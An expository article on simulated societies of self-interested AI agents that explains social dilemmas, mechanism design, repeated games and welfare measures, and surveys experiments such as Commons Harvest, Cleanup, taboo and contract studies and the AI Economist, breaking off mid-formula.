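# Simulated societies of self-interested AI agents under governing rules

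## Selfish agents, rules and social welfare: the basic ideas

A simulated society of self-interested AI agents is a computer model in which many programs pursue their own goals under common rules while researchers measure what happens to the group. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. The goal may be coins, apples or profit, and the rules may be a tax schedule, a fishing quota, an auction procedure or a criminal code. Economists and computer scientists use these models to try out rules that are hard to test on a real population. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates taxes partly because real-world policy experiments are scarce and raise ethical questions. A newer reason for using these models is that AI agents have begun to deal with one another outside the laboratory, and a group of them may behave in ways that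 nobody could predict from studying one agent alone.

An early example of the method came around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very short program that cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. In the 1990s Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, a grid on which simple agents gathered sugar. Steep inequality of wealth appeared although no one had programmed it, a pattern researchers call an emergent outcome. These early agents all followed fixed instructions written by people, whereas the agents in current work learn their behaviour or reason it out from a description of the situation.

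A simulation of this kind needs agents, a goal for each agent, a rule set and a measure of how the group fares. The rule set, or institution, determines who may do what, in what order, with what information and with what consequences. Sometimes one actor, which economists call the planner, sets the rules to make the group better off. The planner may be a person, a formula or another AI.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a society more strictly. Each agent must have an objective that it can pursue even against the other agents or the system as a whole. The objectives need not differ, so traders who all want profit meet this condition, but a team of programs that plans, writes and reviews code for a single purpose does not. The agents must also make their own decisions, and there must be many of them, interacting over a long time. Two or three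 agents haggling over a price are therefore not a society, and Lee, Bu and colleagues judge that no system built so far is one either. Much of the evidence in this field comes from groups about the size of Zheng and colleagues' economies, which held four or ten agents.

### A dilemma for four players

Four players hold 10 coins each. Each decides, without seeing what the others do, how many coins to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whether they contributed or not. A player's payoff is therefore

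payoff = (10 − own contribution) + 1.6 × (all contributions) / 4

Each coin put in the pot becomes 1.6 coins, but only 0.4 comes back to the player who contributed it. The other three players share the remaining 1.2. The table shows one player's payoff from keeping everything and from contributing everything, depending on how many of the others contribute all they have.

| Others who contribute 10 | Payoff from keeping 10 | Payoff from contributing 10 |
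|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |

In every row, a player earns 6 more coins by keeping than by contributing, so a player who cares only about coins will keep them whatever the others do. All four keep everything and end with 10 coins each, although they would have had 16 each if all had contributed everything. This is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated.

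Everyone keeping everything is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A lone contributor would drop from 10 coins to 4. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Everyone would prefer full contribution, but it is not an equilibrium, because any one player could go from 16 coins to 22 by keeping their coins.

Economists call this the public goods game, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general condition. With N players and a multiplier α, each coin a player contributes returns α/N coins to that player, and the dilemma exists when α is between 1 and N. If α is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total and nobody should do it, while if α is above N, contributors get back more than they put in, so even a selfish player contributes.

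### Trained selfishness and instructed selfishness

All of this assumes that players care only about their own coins. AI researchers produce such players in two different ways, and the choice between them affects what we can conclude from a result.

A reinforcement learning agent starts with random behaviour and learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. To make the agent self-interested, the researcher bases the reward only on the agent's own payoff. In Zheng and colleagues' economy, the reward was based on a utility that rose with an agent's coins and fell with its labour. If agents trained this way end up sharing, kindness cannot be the cause, because the reward does not include anyone else's payoff. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these algorithms can settle on poor strategies without any sign that they have done so, and that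 results are sensitive to starting values and technical settings. So when a trained group does badly, the rules may be at fault, or the agents may have missed a better strategy that the rules allowed.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions, based on a role, instructions, a memory and a list of possible actions. Its self-interest comes from a sentence in those instructions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told each model to maximise its own total points, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) described every agent in the prompt as self-interested, rational and far-sighted. The model's behaviour also depends on what it learned from human writing and later training, which can conflict with such instructions.

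Experiments that leave out the sentence stating a goal show how strong those other influences are. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents, all running on the same model, play a public goods game with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6, without stating a goal. Under identical rules, agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. In a two-player game from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B wrote that it wanted to maximise its potential gain, then contributed 50 of its 100 dollars. Another model concluded that a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing, but argued for a small contribution to signal willingness to cooperate.

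Agents do not always follow their payoffs when they can see them, either. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four fairly small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 scenarios of environmental policy. In 12 of the scenarios, the payoffs favoured the environmentally harmful choice for every role. When the prompt described the role's character and motives, the models almost never reached that outcome, even if the prompt also included the complete payoff table. When the researchers removed the descriptions and showed the payoffs, the two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90 per cent of cases, but the Llama and Mistral models still did not.

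When language-model agents cooperate, the rules may have made cooperation serve their interests, or the model may have tended to cooperate from the start. Running the same agents without the rules helps distinguish these explanations. Tewolde and colleagues did this and found that recent models defected nearly every time, so a prior tendency to cooperate is unlikely to explain the cooperation that appeared once contracts and mediators were available. A model may also recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook answer. For that reason, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, removed the name "prisoner's dilemma" from their prompts and labelled the two moves A and B.

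Models can become selfish through training as well as through instructions. In the same experiments, Piche and colleagues took several open language models that initially tended to cooperate and used reinforcement learning to train each on its own reward in three two-player dilemmas. In all three, the average reward settled at the level expected when both players act greedily. The trained agents could also exploit a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily when run at low reasoning effort. A simulation that relies on an off-the-shelf model's cooperative tendencies may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves after a company has trained it to maximize profit.

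### A fine and the planner behind it

Suppose a planner fines the four players for every coin they withhold. Economists call this a sanction, a cost imposed on an agent after it breaks a rule. A player who withholds a coin keeps 1 but gives up the 0.4 it would have earned them in the pot, a net gain of 0.6, so any fine above 0.6 per coin makes contributing more profitable. At 0.7 per coin, a player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute ends with 22 − 7 = 15 coins, against 16 for contributing. Full contribution is now the equilibrium, so nobody pays a fine. At 0.5 per coin, the same player ends with 17, so players still withhold and the fine only makes everybody poorer.

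The fine works only under conditions that are easy to overlook in a simulation, where the programmer can supply them for free:

- The planner must observe contributions. If it detects only half of the withheld coins, the expected penalty halves and the fine has to exceed 1.2.
- It must know the multiplier. Suppose the true figure is 1.2. A contributed coin then returns only 0.3, and a fine of 0.65 that looked sufficient changes nothing. If the true figure is 0.8, the pot destroys value, and a fine of 1 coin would drive all four players from 10 coins down to 8.
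- It must be able to collect from players who may have spent or hidden their coins.
- It must be honest. A planner that pockets the fines profits from every breach, and one that takes bribes may fine the wrong people. (One of the later cases puts a dishonest authority in charge of enforcement.)

The threshold also depends on where the fines go. It is 0.6 if they leave the game. If the planner shares them equally among the four players, as Zheng and colleagues' planner does with tax revenue, an offender gets back a quarter of each fine and the threshold rises to 0.8. Tax design adds a harder problem, because their planner sees agents' earnings but not their skill, so it cannot tell an agent with little ability from an able one who works little.

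Players can also punish one another without a planner. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, members of one institution could spend a token to take three from somebody else. But punishment creates a social dilemma of its own. The punisher gives something up while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows, so each player would rather leave the punishing to others.

### Mechanism design and its limits

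Planners usually lack some of the information they need, and the players who have it may gain by hiding it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with this problem. Designers start from the outcome they want and look for rules under which self-interested players will bring it about, whereas ordinary game theory takes the rules as fixed and predicts how players will behave. Maskin received the Nobel prize for this work, and his prize lecture (2007) uses the word "mechanism" for any institution, procedure or game that determines an outcome.

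The standard example is the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an object is worth 7 coins to Anna. If the best rival bid is 5, a bid of 7 wins the object for 5 and leaves her 2 coins ahead. A bid of 6 would do the same, but a bid of 4 would lose the auction and with it that gain. If the best rival bid is 9, a bid of 7 loses and costs her nothing, while a bid of 10 wins an object worth 7 for the price of 9. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to her. If the winner instead paid her own bid, Anna would have to bid below 7 to gain anything, and how far below would depend on her guesses about the other bids.

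A rule is incentive compatible if each agent's best choice is to tell the truth or do as the rule intends. The second-price auction is incentive compatible, so the object goes to the bidder who values it most, even though the seller does not know anyone's valuation. This is guaranteed only if bidders act separately and the auctioneer follows the rules. Two bidders can agree that one of them will stay away, and an auctioneer who sees a top bid of 7 can invent a rival bid of 6.90 to raise the price.

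According to the revelation principle, if a rule set produces an outcome in equilibrium, another rule set can produce the same outcome by asking players for their private information and giving them an incentive to answer truthfully. Theorists therefore need to examine only truthful rule sets to prove that some goals are out of reach under any rules, however elaborate.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to votes with three or more possible outcomes, which voters may rank in any order. It shows that every voting rule that doesn't involve chance either lets a single voter decide or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. For example, nine citizens choose a low, medium or high tax by plurality. Four favour the high tax, three the low one and two the medium one, with low as their second choice. Honest voting produces the high tax. If the two who favour the medium tax vote for the low one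 instead, it wins by five votes to four, and they prefer that result. The planner can avoid this problem if every citizen has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The planner then asks for each citizen's favourite and adopts the middle one of the nine, which here is the medium tax. No citizen can pull the result closer to their own favourite by exaggerating.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns trade between two parties who each know only their own valuation of a good. When the ranges of possible valuations overlap, no set of rules can ensure trade in every case where the buyer values the good more than the seller does, unless an outsider adds money or one party has to accept deals it expects to lose from. Trade can fail because each party may misstate its valuation to get a better price. For example, if a seller who would accept 4 coins claims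 to need 5.50, and a buyer who would pay 6 claims to have only 4.50, they lose a bargain worth 2 coins in total. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences likewise explained to the general public, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), that buyers and sellers sometimes haggle so hard that they fail to trade.

Neither theorem determines how much a particular rule set loses in a particular setting, or what happens when participants are not perfectly rational, but a simulation can measure both.

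### Repetition and retaliation

Players who expect to meet again may cooperate without a planner. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, the game used in Axelrod's tournaments. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting is better by one point whatever the other player does, just as keeping the coins was always better by six.

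Now let another round follow each round with probability δ, and let both players adopt a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Steady cooperation is worth 2 points in every round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total on average. A player who defects gets 3 points at once and 1 point in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2

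Defecting gains a player one point now but loses one point in each later round, so it isn't worthwhile if the players can expect at least one more round. With δ at 0.8, the value in Tewolde and colleagues' main experiments, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. The threshold is the same for the four players with coins. Holding back gains a player 22 − 16 = 6 coins once, but if the others then stop contributing for good, the player loses 16 − 10 = 6 coins in every later round.

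For cooperation to last, the players must be able to see what the others did, and they must not know which round is the last. If they know, each does best by defecting in that round. Cooperating in the round before it then can't lead to cooperation later, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. Tewolde and colleagues prove a version in which players can sustain the payoffs of any combination of actions that leaves every player better off than some equilibrium of the single game. They can do so in an equilibrium of the repeated game if another round is likely enough. But universal defection is still an equilibrium too, because a player who cooperates when everyone else always defects gets 0 instead of 1, and the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium a group will reach. The models that Piche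 and colleagues trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to defect, even though they could have rewarded and punished each other. When the researchers changed the training so that each agent took account of how its actions affected the other's gains, the models learned to cooperate and to punish greedy partners.

Sustained cooperation can harm outsiders. Rival sellers cooperate in this sense when each keeps prices high for fear of a price war, and their customers pay more as a result.

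### Measures of social welfare

An outcome where every agent gets 16 coins is clearly better than one where every agent gets 10. Most comparisons are harder because some agents gain while others lose. Which outcome is better then depends on how the designer defines social welfare, the number that sums up how well the whole group does.

The oldest measure of social welfare is the sum of the agents' utilities, where an agent's utility is a number for how good the outcome is for that agent. If utility is the number of coins an agent has, the sum is the group's total coins. Zheng and colleagues counted each additional coin a little less than the one before and subtracted the agent's labour. In one of their welfare measures, they also gave poorer agents more weight.

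The Gini coefficient measures only inequality, in either income or wealth. It is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of agents, with each pair counted once, divided by the number of agents times the group's total. It is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one agent in a large group has everything. The tax simulator in *TaxAI* (2023) multiplies the income and wealth coefficients to get a single measure of inequality.

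Zheng and colleagues also used the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini, where N is the size of the group and the factor N/(N − 1) makes equality range from 0 to 1 for any N. The table applies these measures to three outcomes of the coin game and to an invented society with one rich member.

| Society | Coins held | Total | Gini | Equality × productivity |
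|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| One keeps, three contribute | 22, 12, 12, 12 | 58 | 0.13 | 48 |
| Everyone contributes | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| One rich member | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 0.45 | 40 |

The society with the rich member has more total coins than the one in which everyone contributes (100 against 64), but it scores lower on equality times productivity (40 against 64). The Gini coefficient alone is a poor guide to welfare, since it ranks the society where everyone keeps their coins above the one with a single free-rider, although all four players are richer in the latter. The comparison also depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility is the natural logarithm of coins, so that doubling a poor agent's holding counts as much as doubling a rich one's, the society with the rich member leads the one in which everyone contributes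 by only 11.2 to 11.1.

In the last row of the table, the rich member holds 60 coins more than anyone in the first row, but the score is 40 in both rows. This is because, for four agents, equality times productivity is a weighted sum of their coins, with weights of 2 for the poorest, 4/3 and 2/3 for the two in the middle, and 0 for the richest. For a planner that maximises this product, the top earner's work therefore raises the score only through the coins that taxes can pass on to the others.

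## Learning agents that share a harvest: Commons Harvest and Cleanup

A player in the coin game cooperates by choosing a number, but people who share a fishery decide every day where to fish, how long to stay and how to treat their neighbours, and the damage to the stock shows only later. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term sequential social dilemma for games with this structure. In these games, an agent cooperates or defects through its policy, its complete way of turning what it sees into actions, rather than through a single move.

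To test whether a game qualifies as a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues let cooperative and defecting policies play one another and record the average payoffs. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection, more than cooperating with a defector, and more than taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed (defecting against a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one), fear (defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one), or both. The coin game has both.

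One of their games, Gathering, put two agents in a grid world with apples worth one point each. An agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival for a set number of steps. Hits earned no points. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and seldom where apples grew back quickly. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, because firing takes time now and the benefit comes later, while the rival is away. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, concern for the future makes cooperation possible.

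### How the two worlds work

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the world now called Commons Harvest, or Harvest. Twelve agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps. Each sees a window of coloured pixels that reaches 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At every step, an agent moves in one of four directions, turns left or right, stands still, or fires a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. An apple is worth one point, and nothing else affects the score.

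An apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and it grows back faster the more of them there are:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

In an isolated patch of five apple spots arranged in a cross, every spot is within two squares of the other four. When three apples remain, each of the two empty spots has a 0.05 chance of regrowth per step, so the patch produces an apple every 10 steps on average. If an agent picks one more, each of the three empty spots has only a 0.01 chance, and the next apple takes about 33 steps on average. If the agents pick all five, the patch stays bare until the next episode. The agent that takes the extra apple gets the whole point for it, but the slower regrowth affects everyone who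 harvests there.

Cleanup comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents, each with a view of 15 by 15 squares, collect apples from a field, but how fast the apples grow depends on a river elsewhere on the map. At each step, new waste has an even chance of appearing in the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up and stop growing once it covers 40 per cent of the river. Every episode begins just past that point, so no agent gets an apple until one of them cleans the river. Agents clean with a beam. They earn no points for this and cannot pick apples while they are at the river.

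Cleanup is therefore a public goods problem, like the coin game, because cooperators must provide something, while Harvest, where they must leave something alone, is what economists call a commons problem. Hughes and colleagues also used their own version of Harvest, with slower regrowth and five agents. In both games, they replaced the beam's time-out with a fine, so the agent that fired it lost 1 point and the agent it hit lost 50. Other researchers have changed the rules again. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), for example, agents in Cleanup lose a point each time they use the cleaning beam, and the penalty beam also removes its target for 25 steps. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable.

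Hughes and colleagues checked that Cleanup is a dilemma by disabling the cleaning beam for some agents and giving the rest a small reward for the group's success. The group did better when everyone cleaned than when nobody did, but when enough others cleaned, an agent that didn't clean earned more than those that did. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same pattern of payoffs for human players, so the dilemma does not depend on one kind of learning program.

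### Depletion and exclusion

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, and it learned to harvest at a pace that kept the apples growing. Rawat's warning that learning algorithms can settle on poor strategies still applies, but this result makes it less likely that the method cannot learn restraint. Perolat and colleagues then gave each of the twelve agents its own neural network, which learned only from that agent's apples and treated the other agents as part of the surroundings.

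For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered at random and picked any apples they came across. The field stayed full, and the total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. Then the agents became good at finding apples, and the harvest collapsed. At the worst point, around episode 1,500, they stripped the field bare about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

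The total harvest then recovered to slightly above its early level, although no agent had learned to hold back. Agents discovered that when apples were scarce, they could hit a rival with the beam and take the apples it would have taken. Later they did the same when apples were more plentiful. This kept several agents out of the game at any moment, so fewer were harvesting and the apples lasted through the episode. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, groups often used up the apples before the end. *Gossip Agents* (2026) still describes Harvest as a world where sustainability comes from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint.

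In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than the others did on average, and they depleted most of the remaining land. This fits the usual economic argument for property, that an owner who overharvests bears the whole loss instead of sharing it with other users.

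Property also made the agents less equal. Perolat and colleagues built maps divided into walled regions and let all twelve agents fire. Inequality was highest where each region had a single entrance, because the first agent that learned to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples behind it. This lead faded as the others learned, unless one region was more fertile than the rest, in which case the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances per region or no walls, an early start brought no lasting advantage. A planner that maximizes only the total harvest would favor making exclusion easy, but one that maximizes the total multiplied by equality might not.

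The agents also excluded each other too much. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam than by not using it, no matter how many others used it. The equilibrium was therefore for everyone to use the beam, although the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not.

Hughes and colleagues' selfish agents failed in both Harvest and Cleanup, without finding even this partial solution. The fining beam may explain part of the difference. A time-out benefits the agent that fires, because it removes a competitor from the field. An agent that fines a competitor loses a point and leaves the competitor in place, so it benefits only if the competitor learns to behave differently, and everybody shares that benefit. But the studies also differed in regrowth rates, number of agents and learning algorithm, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the beam.

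### Agents that dislike inequality

One remedy is to change what the agents want. Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula from behavioural economics in which people dislike being worse off than others and, to a lesser degree, dislike being better off:

felt reward = own reward − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead)

An agent's average shortfall is how far the other agents are ahead of it, averaged over all of them, with those not ahead counted as zero. Its average lead is calculated the same way from how far the others are behind. Hughes and colleagues compare the penalty for shortfall to envy and the penalty for lead to guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has collected 6 apples and the others 2 each. The leader is 4 apples ahead of every other agent, so its felt reward is 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.8. Each of the others is 4 apples behind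 the leader and level with the other three, so its average shortfall is 1 and its felt reward is 2 − 5 × 1 = −3.

Agents collect apples at different times, so the program compares running totals that give older apples less weight. It also shows these totals to all the agents. An agent with this reward is no longer self-interested, because its reward also depends on what the others receive.

When all five agents in a Cleanup group had guilt, two of them cleaned large amounts of waste in every episode and the total harvest was high. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent in a group of five had a large effect. It fined agents that overharvested, and they learned to stop.

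Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents can learn from each feeling. An agent that feels guilty in Cleanup soon discovers by trial and error that cleaning reduces its guilt, because more apples then grow for the others. A fine can signal to an agent that it did something wrong, but not that it should clean the river. In Harvest the right behaviour is to leave apples alone, so a fine that arrives just as an agent takes too many is a clear signal. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from an early warning about damage that would otherwise show up too late for the agent to connect it with its cause.

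Both feelings have drawbacks. Every successful fine takes 51 points from the group, equal to 51 apples, and these losses offset much of what Harvest groups saved. Guilt requires no fines, but selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, so it works only if most of the group has it. The formula also requires every agent to know what the others earn. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents lack this information. Each learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what another agent observes, to estimate how well it would be doing in the other's place. The experiments also include agents whose own reward is only rescaled, to separate the effect of caring about others from the side effect of changing the reward's scale.

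Hughes and colleagues reject rewarding every agent for the group's total, partly because some agents then learn to do nothing and still collect the reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found another problem when it trained four Cleanup agents on the collective return. One agent came to monopolise the apples while another spent most of its time cleaning. Researchers still use both worlds to look for goals that balance the group's total with how it is distributed among agents, as in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026).

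### A useful taboo and a pointless one

Selfish agents may also behave better because they expect others to punish them. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied how agents learn to enforce and obey a rule. They wanted to understand why human societies have so many rules with no practical purpose. The published account, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of societies that expect men to wear trousers and not skirts.

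Their world contains berries of 24 colours, enough for everybody, so the agents do not face a shared-harvest dilemma. Eight agents from a population of twelve take part in each episode. A berry is worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, and from then on each berry the poisoned agent eats is worth 1 point. By that time the agent has eaten many other berries and can hardly tell which one poisoned it. Agents can also fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points, and the agent it hits loses 35.

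The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first forbade nothing. The second made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one was marked by a change of colour that other agents could see but it could not, and whoever hit a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. The third also made one harmless berry taboo, with the same mark and punishment.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With one, they first became better at hitting marked agents and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry, because breaking the rule now led to punishment. The pointless second taboo sped this up. It produced more offences early in training, which gave the agents more practice at punishing, a skill they could use against offenders of either kind. Later in training, these agents ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with a single taboo, although twice as many kinds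 were forbidden.

Other measurements support this explanation. Across the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos the correlation was weaker, at −0.5, and could more easily be due to chance. The researchers also took agents out of training and put each in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with both taboos were slower to approach the poisonous berry and quicker to punish the marked agent.

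The gain in the group's total reward was temporary. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages, and the advantage of the second taboo remained statistically significant only in the third and fourth after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Avoiding a harmless berry and punishing those who eat it both reduce reward, and these losses eventually offset the benefit of faster learning.

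The experiment also avoids the hardest part of punishment, which is that each player would rather leave it to someone else, as in the coin game. The researchers decided what was forbidden, marked every offender without error and rewarded the punisher. Each punishment still lost the group 20 points overall, but the agent that fired gained points. The result therefore concerns how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for it. It does not show that selfish agents would agree on a useful taboo in Harvest, or uphold one if doing so lowered their own scores.

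### Binding contracts

Entirely selfish agents can still cooperate if they can make binding agreements to transfer points to one another. Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add such agreements in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), also known as "Get It in Writing". Before play begins, one agent proposes a contract that states how many points agents will transfer for particular actions in particular situations. If all the others accept, the program makes the transfers automatically; otherwise, the agents play the original game. The transfers themselves add no points to the total.

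Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma from earlier agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5 points. A lone defector now ends with 1.5 points instead of 3, less than the 2 points for cooperating. A player whose partner defects gets 1.5 points by cooperating but only 1 by defecting too, since the two payments cancel out. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, as long as the payment is above 1 point. Both players gain from this contract, so both have reason to accept it. In Cleanup, a similar contract would pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes, with the other agents sharing the cost. In Harvest, it could make an agent compensate the others for picking an apple where few remain.

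The central theorem is that when contracts are available, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, including after somebody has refused a contract. The other agents will accept any contract that leaves them at least as well off as having none, so the proposer can offer them just that much and keep the rest. Even a selfish proposer therefore wants to maximize the group's total, because that maximizes its own share.

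The proof needs strong assumptions. The agents must observe the full state of the game, payments must be certain, and the available contracts must be able to attach a suitable payment to any action in any situation. The theorem does not conflict with the Myerson–Satterthwaite result about failed trades, because these agents have no private valuations to misstate.

The theorem also does not guarantee a fair division. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a fixed fee of 1 point to the contract. The other player would then end with 1 point, the same as under mutual defection, and the proposer would end with 3. The total would be 4, the same as if they had shared equally.

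In experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, standard learning algorithms found socially optimal behaviour once agents could make contracts. The pollution and shared-resource simulations fall outside the theorem if agents see only their own surroundings. Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024) address this in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* with a weaker result, that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare in equilibrium even when agents see only part of the world. A larger set is also harder for learning agents to search, so a designer has to choose which contracts to allow.

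Of these remedies, only contracts both leave the agents' goals unchanged and let the agents choose the payments themselves. But the program has to detect every relevant action and collect every debt, as the planner in the coin game did.

### Small networks and frontier models

The agents in the 2017 experiments had networks that were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Leibo and colleagues also varied the network size and found that larger networks did not always make agents more cooperative. They made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Coordination is the harder skill there, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. In both games, more capacity helped agents learn whichever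 profitable behaviour was more difficult, so more capable agents would not necessarily avoid the trap.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests far more capable agents, current frontier language models, in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. None fully resolved either dilemma, although some showed promise. In Cleanup, one agent reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The agents saw only their own apple rewards, so they may have overlooked how much those rewards depended on others' cleaning.

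The study measures how widely a team shared the work by squaring each agent's share of the cleaning, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if a single agent does all the cleaning. It would be 2 if two agents split all the cleaning, much as in Hughes and colleagues' successful groups, so a team can have a good harvest and still depend on a minority of its members.

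These results weaken the objection about small networks, but they do not reproduce the early experiments. The language models already had knowledge and habits from their training, whereas Perolat and colleagues' agents learned everything from the apples they collected. The 2026 study therefore supports the claim that the temptation to free-ride persists in capable agents, but it cannot confirm the sequence of plenty, collapse and recovery, which depended on agents that started with no knowledge.

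The simplicity of the worlds is a more serious limitation. Perolat and colleagues point out that people who manage a common resource bargain, try to reach consensus and appeal to officials, and that their agents could do none of this. Some of the agents' behaviour has been seen in people, though. Lobster fishers have divided their grounds into territories, and so have people who played a similar game in the laboratory. This makes the link between exclusion and conservation more credible, but it is not evidence for the exact yields or for how many users a real fishery could support.

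In another recent line of work, language models write the agents' programs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) tests this approach on several games, including a ten-agent version of Cleanup. Because the process optimises the code for all the agents together, the paper treats any cooperation as a product of joint design, not as an equilibrium among selfish agents. If ten owners each controlled one agent, an owner might still gain by replacing the shared code with a program that only harvests.

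## Taxing self-interested workers: the AI Economist

In Commons Harvest and Cleanup, researchers wrote all the rules except the contracts that agents proposed to one another. The AI Economist adds a planner, an artificial government that learns which rules work best. Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce Research and Harvard trained it to set income taxes while the workers it taxed learned to earn more and pay less tax.

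A government can tax high earners to support low earners, but the tax makes extra work less rewarding, so people work less and there is less income to share. A tax on ability would avoid this, because people cannot change their ability, but the government cannot observe it. Economists have solved this problem for simple models in which people decide once how much to work and do not interact. Zheng and colleagues wanted to design taxes for an economy that includes trade and runs for many years, which is too complicated to solve exactly.

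### The Gather-Trade-Build world

The simulation has either four agents on a 25-by-25 grid or ten agents on a 40-by-40 grid. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares, and agents collect them by moving onto those squares. An agent can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its skill. Each agent's skill is fixed, and skill varies between agents. The coins come from outside the model, as if the rest of the economy were buying the houses.

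Agents can also trade by posting offers to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone for up to 10 coins. An offer stays open for 50 steps. If one agent asks 3 coins for a stone and another then bids 8, they trade at 3, the price of the older offer.

Every action costs labour: 2.1 for building, 0.21 for moving or gathering and 0.05 for trading. An agent's utility is

utility = (C^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

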